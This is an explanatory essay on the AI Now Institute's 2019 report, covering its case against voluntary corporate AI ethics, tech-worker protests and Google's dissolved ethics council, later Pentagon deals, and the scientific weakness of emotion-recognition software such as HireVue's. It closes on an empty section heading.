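# AI Now's 2019 report on corporate AI ethics, worker protest and regulation

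## What the report is and what it argues

The *AI Now 2019 Report*, by Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2019), is the fourth in a yearly series of surveys of the social effects of artificial intelligence. The AI Now Institute, a research center then at New York University (NYU), published it on December 12, 2019. Much of it concerns people who had begun to resist the technology, such as tenants who fought facial recognition in their buildings, students who protested tech companies' contracts with border agencies, and employees who objected to what they were building. Crawford and colleagues credited these groups, rather than companies' own ethics programs, with most of the limits placed on AI so far, and they wanted lawmakers to turn that pressure into binding rules.

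### The institute and its authors

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the institute. It grew out of a 2016 symposium they ran with the White House on AI's near-term social effects, and it opened at NYU in November 2017. The *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first university research center to focus specifically on AI's social significance.

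Both founders also worked for companies they wrote about. The 2018 report's author list also affiliates Crawford with Microsoft Research and Whittaker with Google. Whittaker left Google in July 2019, five months before the AI Now report came out. On July 16, SiliconANGLE's *Google employee involved with walkout protest leaves the company* (2019) reported her departure. She had been a leading organizer of the 2018 walkout, in which Google employees around the world protested the company's handling of sexual misconduct. The other fourteen authors included AI Now staff and fellows such as Rashida Richardson, the director of policy, and the postdoctoral researchers Sarah Myers West and Erin McElroy.

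The report credits worker organizing with restraining technology companies, and one of its authors was an organizer. Most of the events it describes are public record, but how much credit organizers deserve is a judgment, and the authors were partly judging their own side.

The AI Now Institute has since left the university. It has been independent since mid-2022 and takes no money from corporate donors. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who co-wrote the 2019 report, now run it, and Whittaker is its chief advisor.

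### A synthesis, with forty pages of notes

The report consists of about sixty pages of argument and forty pages of endnotes. The endnotes, about 500 of them, cite news investigations, academic papers and legal filings. The report includes no experiments or new dataset of its own.

The chapter on health, reprinted in KHIT Blog's *The 2019 AI Now Institute Report* (2019), is typical of how the report argues. It opens with what AI can do for patients, then quickly turns to Project Nightingale, a partnership in which, according to a whistleblower, the hospital chain Ascension gave Google patient records without removing identifying details. It then describes a lawsuit against Google and the University of Chicago Medical Center over patient records, a study that linked two supposedly anonymous sets of health records, and another that reconstructed patients' faces from MRI scans. The authors conclude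 from these cases that even strict compliance with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, leaves patients exposed.

Each claim in the report is about as strong as the source in its endnote. A synthesis like this can establish that a harm happens and that controversies in hospitals, warehouses and police departments have something in common. It can't show how often the harm happens, because the authors looked for harms and for resistance to them, so systems that worked without incident mostly don't appear.

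### The argument

The report first argues that AI systems tend to give information and control to whoever deploys them, usually those who already had more power, such as employers, landlords, police forces and welfare agencies. Crawford and colleagues write of companies that use AI to "aggressively manage and control workers". They also discuss Amazon's Ring doorbell, which records whoever comes to the door. Police departments that partner with Amazon can request the footage through a portal. Crawford and Whittaker counted over 400 such partnerships in an October talk previewing the report's themes, published as AI Now Institute's *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (2019). By December the count was more than 700, according to the passages quoted in The Next Web's *AI Now 2019 report slams government use of facial recognition, biased AI* (2019).

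This claim applies even when the software makes no mistakes. In October, the founders said that Michigan's MiDAS system, which flagged people for unemployment-benefit fraud, was wrong 93 percent of the time and falsely accused more than 40,000 residents. But they also said that a perfectly accurate facial recognition system would do unequal harm, since police watch and arrest some groups more than others. Crawford called such systems "dangerous when they fail, and harmful when they work". If that is right, a company that removes the bias from its product has dealt with only part of the problem.

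Next comes the claim that corporate ethics leaves this distribution of power where it was. The fullest statement of the reasoning is in the 2018 report, in a chapter titled "Why Ethics is Not Enough". A published principle lets outsiders compare a company's decision with its promise after the fact. It gives them no view of how the company decided and no means to reverse the decision. Meanwhile the existence of the principle may persuade legislators that they needn't act. (Critics call this "ethics washing": using the language or institutions of ethics to deflect scrutiny or avoid binding rules.)

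Whittaker and colleagues supported this argument with two pieces of evidence. The first was a study in which telling software engineers to consider their profession's code of ethics had no observed effect on their decisions, compared with a control group. The study tested whether reading a code changes an engineer's judgment, so it doesn't show what happens in a company that has a review body with a veto. The second was that Google promised in June 2018 not to build technology that contravenes human rights principles, and within months journalists revealed that it was developing a censored search engine for China. This is better evidence, because the promise was specific and the project went ahead anyway, though it covers only one project at one company.

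Finally, the report argues that law and pressure from outside management can change what companies do. Its best-known sentence, which The Next Web put at the top of its story, says that community groups, workers, journalists and researchers, rather than corporate ethics policies, had been "primarily responsible" for pushing companies and governments to set limits on AI. The October talk gave these examples: San Francisco banned city use of facial recognition in May 2019 after a campaign by local groups; a coalition in New York drove Amazon to give up its planned second headquarters in Queens; and California passed AB-5, a law meant to give ride-share drivers the protections of employees.

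AI Now's 2019 report argues that what little restraint there was on risky AI came mainly from outsiders. It says the spread of facial recognition and other risky AI had "barely slowed down".

Even in that modest form, the claim is hard to prove from a list of protests without also looking at cases where a company held back on its own, and there were some. In April 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to sell facial recognition to a California police agency because of human rights concerns. But Microsoft employees had been protesting the company's contract with US immigration authorities since the previous summer, so it isn't clear whether the refusal came from policy or pressure. The wins on the list were also less secure than they looked in 2019. California voters exempted app-based drivers from AB-5 in November 2020, after Uber, Lyft and other companies paid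 for a ballot measure.

### The twelve recommendations

The report opens with its recommendations. The table summarizes each one and lists its addressee, which is implied where the report doesn't name one.

| No. | What the authors ask for | Addressed to | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No affect recognition (software that claims to infer emotions) in decisions that shape people's lives and opportunities | Regulators | Ban |
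| 2 | No facial recognition in sensitive social and political settings until there is full study of the risks and adequate regulation | Governments and businesses | Moratorium |
| 3 | Structural change to address racism, misogyny and lack of diversity in the industry | AI companies | Internal reform |
| 4 | Research on bias that goes past technical fixes to the politics and consequences of AI | Researchers | Change in research |
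| 5 | Publication of the AI industry's climate impact | Governments | Mandatory disclosure |
| 6 | Power for workers to contest exploitative and invasive AI, with help from unions | Employers and lawmakers (implied) | Right |
| 7 | Power for tech workers to know what they are building and to contest harmful uses | Technology companies (implied) | Right |
| 8 | Broader biometric privacy laws that cover public and private bodies | US states | Regulation |
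| 9 | Rules for joining public and private surveillance systems | Lawmakers | Regulation |
| 10 | Impact assessments that cover climate, health and geographical displacement | Lawmakers and agencies (implied) | Wider assessment |
| 11 | An account of risks, and better records of where models and data come from | Machine learning researchers | Disclosure |
| 12 | Informed consent before any use of personal data in health-related AI | Lawmakers | Right |

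Only the first of the report's twelve recommendations is a ban, and it applies to important decisions rather than to every use. Six name a public authority. The report does not recommend that companies write ethical principles or appoint ethics boards.

### What changed after 2018

A year earlier, the institute had asked for such boards. The third of its ten recommendations in 2018 was that companies set up internal accountability structures that "go beyond ethics guidelines", such as seats for rank-and-file employees on the board of directors, external ethics advisory boards, and independent monitoring. The 2018 report also criticized Google for publishing AI principles without naming an ethics board. Google named one in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later.

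The institute's 2017 report already said that ethics codes needed strong oversight behind them, and its 2018 report made most of the case against relying on them, so it would be too strong to call the 2019 position a reversal. The 2018 report recommended an advisory board as part of a package that also gave employees a vote and let third-party experts audit systems and publish their findings. The 2019 report dropped the advisory board and the employee seat on the board of directors from its demands, though its twelve recommendations don't reject either. It instead called for employees to have a right to know and to contest.

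The recommendations on facial and affect recognition changed more sharply. In 2018 Whittaker and colleagues wanted "stringent regulation" of both, with clear limits and a right for communities to refuse them. The 2019 report called for a ban on affect recognition and a moratorium on facial recognition. It also dropped some demands from its headline list, including calls for AI vendors to waive trade secrecy when they sell to governments and for consumer agencies to police exaggerated marketing.

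### The law in 2019

The report came out when almost no law had been written specifically for AI, and it covers several early attempts. One was the algorithmic impact assessment, a documented review of an automated system's likely effects on people, done before the system is used. AI Now had published its own framework for these in April 2018, modeled on environmental impact assessments. Under this framework, a public agency would have to disclose the systems it planned to use and let outside experts examine them for problems such as skewed training data. Recommendation 10 in the 2019 report would have widened the range of effects a review must cover.

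Impact assessments have fared better than most of the report's recommendations. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since April 2019, requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire that sorts each system into one of four impact levels, with stricter safeguards at higher levels. In a March 2024 memo, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to assess AI that affects people's rights or safety. The Trump administration rewrote the memo in April 2025 but kept the assessments for "high-impact" uses. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes a similar duty, mainly on public bodies, but that duty has not yet taken effect. Under these rules, agencies mostly review their own systems, whereas AI Now had proposed outside scrutiny.

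The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have extended the idea to business. Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced it in April 2019. The bill would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to require large companies and data brokers to check their high-risk automated systems for inaccuracy, bias and threats to privacy, and to fix what they found. It never came to a vote. Its sponsors introduced revised versions in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and Congress has passed none of them.

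A 2018 New York City law set up a task force to recommend how agencies should disclose automated decision systems, test them for bias and deal with people the systems harm. The task force delivered its final report in November 2019, a few weeks before AI Now's. AI Now faulted the task force for weak public engagement and for leaving out the police, whose systems were among the most contested in the city. Mayor Bill de Blasio responded to the task force by creating the post of algorithms officer, which his successor folded into a larger technology office in 2022. Two later city laws did more. A 2020 law requires the police to post a draft policy at least 90 days before they use a new surveillance tool, and the public then has 45 days to comment. This is close to the early public scrutiny in AI Now's framework, although the police commissioner only has to consider the comments. A 2022 law requires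 agencies to report every year on the algorithmic tools they have used, so the public learns of a tool only after it has been used.

The people whom MiDAS had wrongly accused took their suit to the Michigan Supreme Court, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle it.

### Reception

The press covered the report widely, mostly as a call for regulation. Reuters led with the call for a ban on affect recognition. Biometric Update's *AI Now calls for ban on affect recognition* repeated that story and added a reply from HireVue, a hiring-software maker that the authors had criticized. A HireVue spokeswoman said the product helped remove human bias from hiring. Inquirer's *Researchers call for harnessing, regulation of AI* gave more space to tech workers' rights and the industry's lack of diversity. CSET, a Georgetown University center in Washington that studies technology and national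 security, put the report on its reading list.

Criticism of the report as a whole is scarce. The most direct is a blog post, *AI Now?* (2019), whose writer had expected a balanced summary of the year in AI and found a political document with nothing positive in it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a weightier version of the complaint, though about the general attitude and not this report. Its *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that most innovations do good and pose little risk, so governments that restrict AI over speculative harms will lose real benefits. It recommends that they wait for specific problems and write targeted rules for those. ITIF's vice president, Daniel Castro, testified beside Whittaker at a House hearing a month after the report came out. She called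 for a halt to facial recognition, while Castro (2020), in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, offered to discuss "opportunities for better oversight".

The blogger overstated the case on benefits. According to the report's health chapter, machine learning can accurately detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and some skin cancers, but there was little research on whether patients ended up healthier. Still, the report offers little help in weighing AI's benefits against its harms.

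The charge of selectiveness is stronger, as the health chapter shows. The authors cite an algorithm from the company Optum that was meant to find high-risk patients but went by how much care people had used, so it missed people who needed care and couldn't get it. They conclude that more data won't always cure bias and that one has to understand the social setting. That's true of this case. But Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who exposed the flaw in *Science* in October 2019, also reported that changing what the algorithm predicted cut the bias by 84 percent. Seeing the problem took social knowledge, but a technical fix then removed most of it, which counts against the report's call for research to move past technical fixes.

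ITIF's objection about speculative harms doesn't apply to much of the report, because many of the harms it describes, including those in Michigan, had already happened. The objection does apply to the proposed moratorium on facial recognition, which would last until the risks are "fully studied" and regulation is "adequate". The blogger asked who would decide when those conditions are met, and suspected it would be people like the report's authors. Recommendation 2 doesn't specify who. San Francisco's ban avoids this problem because the elected supervisors who passed it can also amend or repeal it.

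## Google's dissolved ethics board and the workers who opposed it

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI that analyzed drone footage. Google said it wouldn't renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Kowitt (2019), in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*, traced Google's short-lived ethics board, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), partly to the same backlash. So worker pressure, which AI Now credited with restraining AI, had also helped produce the kind of corporate ethics program that AI Now criticized.

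### From announcement to dissolution

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced the council on March 26, 2019. Walker's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) listed eight members, including the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The council was to meet four times that year, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions. It could advise on subjects such as facial recognition but had no power to make decisions.

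Two appointments drew objections. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defense industry, and her appointment reopened the argument over Maven. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and had opposed a bill to ban discrimination over sexual orientation and gender identity. On March 30 Acquisti declined his seat, writing that he didn't think the council was "the right forum" for him.

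On April 1 a group called Googlers Against Transphobia published a petition for James's removal, which Gizmodo reprinted in full. The petitioners argued that AI does most harm to people who already face discrimination, such as trans people whom software fails to recognize and immigrants whom agencies profile, and that a council on AI's risks should therefore have representatives of these groups at its center. They said Google was treating James's hostility to these groups as a legitimate point of view by appointing her. They also said that the person who took credit for choosing James had defended the choice as "diversity of thought". Google didn't answer Fortune's questions at the time, so this account of the defense comes from the company's opponents.

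By that evening 855 Google employees had signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). The total reached nearly 2,500, according to Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins* (2019) and most other coverage. Published counts range from about 2,300 to 2,556, probably because people counted on different days. On April 4 Google added a note to its announcement saying it was ending the council, which "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment.

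AI Now's founders, Crawford and Whittaker, both signed the petition as outside supporters. Whittaker, who still worked at Google, also publicly denounced James's appointment, as Daily Maverick's *Google protest leader Meredith Whittaker is leaving the company* (2019) recounts.

### The case against corporate ethics

The institute had written in 2018 that outsiders can't enforce a company's principles, and Crawford and colleagues saw the council as an example of this problem. To explain why it occurs, they drew on the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, whose 2019 paper *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* compares AI with medicine. Many AI principles resemble those of medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's choices, be fair. Mittelstadt argued that such principles work for doctors because of the institutions around them. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe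 the patient a legal duty. A long record of cases shows them how to apply a vague word like "harm", and those who ignore the rules can lose their license or face a lawsuit. AI developers mostly have none of this, and their employer's interests may conflict with those of the people their software affects.

Principles could still be useful. Medicine had to build those institutions, and Mittelstadt proposed building some for AI, including licenses for developers of high-risk systems.

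The report uses Microsoft as an example. In December 2018 the company published six principles for facial recognition, including a promise not to deploy it where it would endanger democratic freedoms. Six months later its venture fund joined a $74 million investment in AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company. In October 2019 NBC News reported that the Israeli military was using AnyVision's software to watch Palestinians in the West Bank. Microsoft then hired a team led by the former US attorney general Eric Holder to investigate.

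The investigators finished in March 2020, after the AI Now report came out. They found AnyVision's software at checkpoints between Israel and the West Bank, but concluded that it didn't power a mass surveillance program there, which had been the most serious allegation. Microsoft sold its stake anyway and stopped making minority investments in companies that sell facial recognition, because a minority investor has too little control over how customers use it. Microsoft had more or less conceded AI Now's point about enforcement, and it had investigated only after journalists did.

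The report also questioned two alternatives to company principles. Some advocates wanted to rely on international human rights law, which has agreed texts and some courts to apply it. But that law mainly binds governments, and it is hard to enforce against a company or a powerful state. Others wanted to teach engineers ethics, but an engineer who has learned to spot a problem may still have no say in whether the product ships.

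### What a working board might have done

ATEAC is weak evidence for this argument because it never met, so nobody knows whether its advice would have been good or whether Google would have followed it. The petition also asked Google to remove one member, but Google chose to end the whole council, which the organizers still celebrated. The episode does show that employees could make an advisory board unworkable within days, though it didn't stop Google from building or selling anything.

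Bryson thought the protest had done harm. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson wrote that the members were going to spend a full day of their first meeting testing a draft policy on facial recognition. Google had said in December 2018 that its cloud business wouldn't sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through the policy questions, so the members had a real decision to influence. Bryson believed that everyone would be less safe without that meeting, including the communities in whose name people had attacked the council.

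She is probably right that something useful was lost, but it is hard to say how much, because she was predicting how a meeting would have gone. She also wrote that the council was never meant to have executive control over Google, so the company could have taken the advice it liked and ignored the rest.

Most critics at the time wanted a stronger board rather than none. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* collected suggestions from a dozen experts. AI Now's Rashida Richardson said that ethics boards could be a great benefit if they were publicly accountable and had "real oversight authority", and that companies should disclose how they pick members and what the board may do. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group, wanted a board that could reject projects. Irina Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, pointed out that four meetings a year were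 unlikely to affect products that change constantly. Vox's Kelsey Piper, quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), proposed that the board publish its recommendations and that Google say whether it had followed them, and why.

Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier later turned such suggestions into a list of design choices in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023). A company has to decide what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it gets. ATEAC does badly on this list because its task was vague, Google picked its members, and its decisions would not have been binding.

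In 2020 the legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned that some critics had gone from exposing ethics washing to dismissing ethics altogether, which she called "ethics bashing". In her view, ethics washing and ethics bashing both mistakenly treat ethics as a tool rather than a way of working out what one ought to do. Anyone who says that a technology is unjust is already making a moral argument. The ATEAC petition supports her view, since it accused Google of betraying its stated values. Employees can appeal to a company's principles even when nobody can enforce them.

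Unlike ATEAC, the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted long enough to show whether the company would follow its advice. Axon set up the board in 2018 and in 2019 accepted its advice to keep facial recognition off body cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition. The board had helped keep one product off the market for six years, which is more than one would expect from the AI Now report, but it couldn't make Axon keep following its advice.

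### Which protests changed a decision

The report documents organizing well beyond the opposition to ATEAC. About 20,000 Google employees joined the November 2018 walkout. More than 2,000 students at dozens of universities pledged not to work with Palantir, a data company that supplies US immigration authorities. Contract workers were among the first to organize, although they had less protection than regular employees. According to the AI Now Institute, they make up more than half the workforce at many tech companies. In April 2019, Google told its US suppliers to pay contract staff at least $15 an hour and provide health insurance. That September, Google contractors in Pittsburgh voted to join the United Steelworkers.

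The results were mixed, as the main campaigns by regular employees show.

| Campaign | What workers wanted | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | An end to the Pentagon drone contract | Let the contract lapse |
| Walkout, Google, 2018 | Changes to how Google handled harassment, and a worker on the board of directors | Ended forced arbitration for employees; gave them no board seat |
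| Dragonfly, Google, 2018–19 | An end to the censored search engine for China | Said in July 2019 that it had ended the project |
| Army headsets, Microsoft, 2019 | Cancellation of a $480 million contract | Kept the contract |
| Climate letter, Amazon, 2019 | A company-wide climate plan and no custom services for oil extraction | Pledged net-zero carbon by 2040; kept its oil customers |
| Border agencies, Google, 2019 | A promise not to work for them | Made no such promise |
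| Immigration enforcement, GitHub, 2019 | Cancellation of a software contract | Kept the contract |

Maven is the clearest success, because workers made a specific demand and Google met it. Google then wrote principles that led it to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract later that year. The outcome of Dragonfly is harder to credit to workers alone, because members of Congress and human rights groups had also attacked the project. The Amazon letter, with 8,695 names, falls between the two. Amazon announced its pledge one day before a planned employee walkout, so it was probably responding at least partly to its staff, but it refused their demand on oil.

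Every campaign in the table that opposed immigration enforcement failed. The value of the contracts doesn't explain this well, since GitHub's was worth only about $200,000, far less than the Maven contract. Perhaps companies thought refusing a federal agency over a central policy of the sitting president would cost them more than the contract was worth.

Organizers also took risks. Whittaker wrote in April 2019 that after Google dissolved the council, it told her to abandon her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay. Claire Stapleton, another walkout organizer, said that managers had tried to demote her. *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* (Kowitt, 2019) also reported Google's denial that it had retaliated. In November 2019, two weeks before the AI Now report came out, Google fired four employees who had been active in protests. Google said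 they had broken its data-security rules, but they said it was punishing them for organizing. A year later the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labor law, issued a complaint, which is not a ruling, accusing Google of illegally firing one of the four, Laurence Berland, and a fifth employee. The firings help explain why the report asked for a right to contest harmful projects, since without one workers can protest only as far as their employer tolerates it.

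### Google's revised principles and the Pentagon deal

On February 4, 2025, Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It could do this without anyone's permission. The removal is about the best evidence there is for what AI Now said about voluntary principles, because these had worked. Google had given up a chance at a very large contract because of them, but it still dropped the list less than seven years after adopting it.

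Microsoft's staff had more success that year, though the company fired employees who disrupted its events and occupied an executive's office to protest its work for the Israeli military. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli intelligence unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft credited the newspaper, and it's hard to tell how much the protests contributed. The company kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

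The largest dispute began in February 2026, when the Pentagon told the AI company Anthropic to accept "all lawful use" of its models and give up contract terms that barred autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon the same week.

Google was negotiating too. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, tried to stop Google from accepting similar terms. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a petition in which about 250 colleagues asked Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to oppose any such deal. More than 600 employees then signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. Google signed anyway in late April. Its contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It says the AI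 "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto what the government does.

Turner had also drafted a plan for a seven-member review body that addressed several of ATEAC's weaknesses. The body would only have advised, but an annual report to all AI staff would have recorded any decision by management to overrule it. To dissolve it, management would have had to give notice and disclose the body's open findings. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, sent the plan to policy staff, who according to Turner never gave him an assessment. Turner then quit. He is a party to the dispute, and he warns that readers can't verify his account of private conversations. The contract terms, however, come from press reports.

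Hassabis has defended the new approach by saying the world has become more dangerous and companies need to work with governments. He says a project's benefits must still substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner objects that this isn't a principle, because one commits to a principle in advance. He also doubts that Google can weigh benefits and harms when it won't know what the military does with its models. According to Turner, even Anthropic doesn't know what part, if any, its model Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

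Some of what happened in 2026 counts against AI Now's view of corporate ethics. In February Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Anthropic kept to its own limits despite a serious threat to its business. Nobody has shown that staff protests forced either decision. Protest did have longer-lasting effects than the 2019 scorecard suggests. In March The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven eight years earlier.

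In May, after the deal, DeepMind's London staff asked Google to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals* lists their demands, including a renewed ban on AI weapons, independent ethics oversight and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks.

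Others left, including a director who resigned in June over the military contracts, as Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, resigned in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasted her with the many AI researchers who had recently quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity. None of these departures has led Google to cancel the deal.

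On November 12 the two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the UK body that handles union recognition disputes, to allow a ballot. About 1,000 staff would be eligible for membership, and the law would require Google to respect the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). That would give workers a standing that petitions have not. But Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that the recognition Google turned down in May covered bargaining over "pay, hours and holiday". Even if the unions win, Google may not have to negotiate over who buys its AI.

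## The call to ban software that reads emotions

Crawford and colleagues called for a ban on affect recognition in important decisions, such as hiring people, pricing insurance, assessing patients' pain and judging how well pupils are doing. According to NDTV, they made the ban their top priority because the science didn't justify the technology and there was still time to stop it from spreading. Companies were already selling the technology, and Biometric Update reported a forecast that the market would reach $90 billion by 2024.

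AI Now's founders, Crawford and Whittaker, had warned about such software a year earlier. In an email to The Intercept (2018), they singled out Faception, which claimed to detect terrorists from their faces, and HireVue, which recorded job applicants and used their expressions to predict how well they would do the job.

### From a face to a decision

Affect recognition software usually starts by finding a face in a photograph or video. It then classifies the face's movements, often with the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue that numbers each visible movement (a lowered brow is 4), and matches the pattern to an emotion. A lowered brow, tense eyelids and tight lips, for example, count as anger. Many newer systems skip the catalogue and learn to match faces to emotions from photographs that people have labeled. Someone then uses the emotion scores to make a decision or to judge a trait,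 such as how an applicant would treat customers.

Computers are fairly good at identifying facial movements. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best programs agree with trained human coders roughly 90 percent of the time when a face is well lit and seen from the front. In a 2017 contest that used everyday photographs, accuracy was below 83 percent. Better engineering can presumably close that gap. The AI Now report objected mainly to software inferring a feeling from those movements, and to employers or schools then inferring something about the person from that feeling.

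### What a scowl tells an employer

Crawford and colleagues relied heavily on Barrett's review of more than a thousand published findings. The reviewers examined whether people's faces reveal six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. A face reveals an emotion only if people usually make the expected face when they feel that emotion, which the reviewers call reliability, and rarely make that face at other times, which they call specificity.

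Reliability was low. The largest statistical summary in the review pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22 percent of emotional episodes, and the correlation between expression and emotion was 0.31, which is better than chance but weak. In one study of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 gave the cheek-raising smile that supposedly marks real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. Specificity is mostly unknown, because few studies reported how often people made the face without feeling the emotion.

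The meaning of an expression also depends on context and culture. Westerners associate a wide-eyed, gasping face with fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read it as a threat. The older evidence for universal expressions came largely from experiments in which people matched a posed face to an emotion word or story from a short list, so someone who would have called a scowl "puzzled" had to pick something else.

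People scowl about 25 percent of the time when they are angry, Barrett said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, and they also scowl when they concentrate or have a stomach ache. Suppose 40 of 1,000 job applicants are angry at some moment in their interviews. At that rate, about 10 of them will scowl. Suppose also that 10 percent of the other 960, or 96 people, scowl for another reason, such as concentrating on a hard question. A program that scores every scowl as anger will flag 106 applicants, 96 of them wrongly, and will miss 30 of the 40 who are angry.

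The 40 and the 10 percent are invented for illustration. But for even half of the flagged applicants to be angry, only about 1 percent of the applicants who aren't angry could be scowling, and a vendor who doesn't know that rate can't say what its anger score means. Even if the score were accurate, the employer would still have to work out whether the anger matters for the job, since an applicant who is furious about a bad internet connection may be very patient with customers.

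### Rhue's basketball players

The AI Now report also used evidence of racial bias. For *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Rhue ran official portraits of professional basketball players through two commercial programs, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Rhue wrote in The Conversation that the 400 portraits made a good test because the players are similar in age, clothing and build, and look at the camera. On average, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's program scored them as three times as contemptuous.

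One comparison involved Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white. Face++ gave them nearly equal smile scores, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100. It rated Hayward 59.7 percent happy and 0.13 percent angry, but Collison 39.2 percent happy and 27 percent angry.

Crawford and colleagues repeated Rhue's summary that both programs scored Black players more negatively "no matter how much they smiled". This is right for Face++ but too strong for Microsoft's program, for which the gap disappeared as the smiles widened, according to the abstract of Rhue's paper. Nobody recorded what the players felt, so the test can't establish which scores were correct. The test is still good evidence of bias because Rhue compared players with similar smiles, though the portraits may have differed in other ways, such as lighting.

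A vendor could retrain its program until the racial gap closed. That would be worth doing, but if the scores don't correlate with emotion, they would still be uninformative for people of every race.

### HireVue and Microsoft

HireVue sold video interviews to employers such as Hilton and Unilever. Applicants answered questions on camera, and software analyzed their facial movements, tone of voice and words. MIT Technology Review reported that this produced an "employability score" for comparing applicants, and that more than 100 companies had used it to score over a million people.

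On November 6, 2019, five weeks before the AI Now report, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to act against HireVue. EPIC's *In re HireVue* lists the charges, including that HireVue falsely denied using facial recognition. HireVue had told applicants that it didn't track facial features "for identity recognition purposes", according to the complaint's text in the AI Incident Database. This charge seems weak if facial recognition means identifying someone, since HireVue was analyzing expressions. EPIC made a better point when it said nobody had shown that HireVue's product could measure "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence", as the company claimed.

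HireVue replied that its software reduced human bias. This claim has some merit, because asking every applicant the same questions probably makes interviews fairer, but an employer can do that without analyzing anyone's face.

Illinois had already passed the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which took effect in January 2020. It requires employers to tell applicants that AI will analyze their video, explain how the AI works and what characteristics it uses, get their consent, and delete the video within 30 days if they ask. The act doesn't require the software to work and sets no penalty. It also doesn't guarantee another kind of interview to applicants who refuse, so those who need the job have little real choice.

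On January 12, 2021, HireVue announced that it would stop relying on facial analysis and acknowledged the public outcry (EPIC, 2021). The company also said its research found that facial analysis added little to what it could predict from applicants' words. Outside pressure probably played a part, as AI Now would expect, but HireVue was also giving up something it no longer needed. The Federal Trade Commission never announced any action on the complaint.

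HireVue continued to score what applicants said. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman whom the software company Intuit had turned down for promotion after a HireVue video interview. The ACLU argued that automated speech recognition works worse for deaf speakers. HireVue denied that Intuit had used an AI assessment in that case.

Microsoft's retreat is harder to credit to protesters. In June 2022 it withdrew the emotion scores from its Face API, the program Rhue had tested, and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. It said scientists don't agree on what emotions are or on whether they can be inferred from faces across cultures. No law required the withdrawal. Microsoft acted under its own responsible-AI standard, which is a point in favor of the internal ethics programs that AI Now distrusted. Amazon kept a similar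 feature but states in its documentation that the scores describe how a face looks and don't determine what the person feels.

### Newer systems and newer evidence

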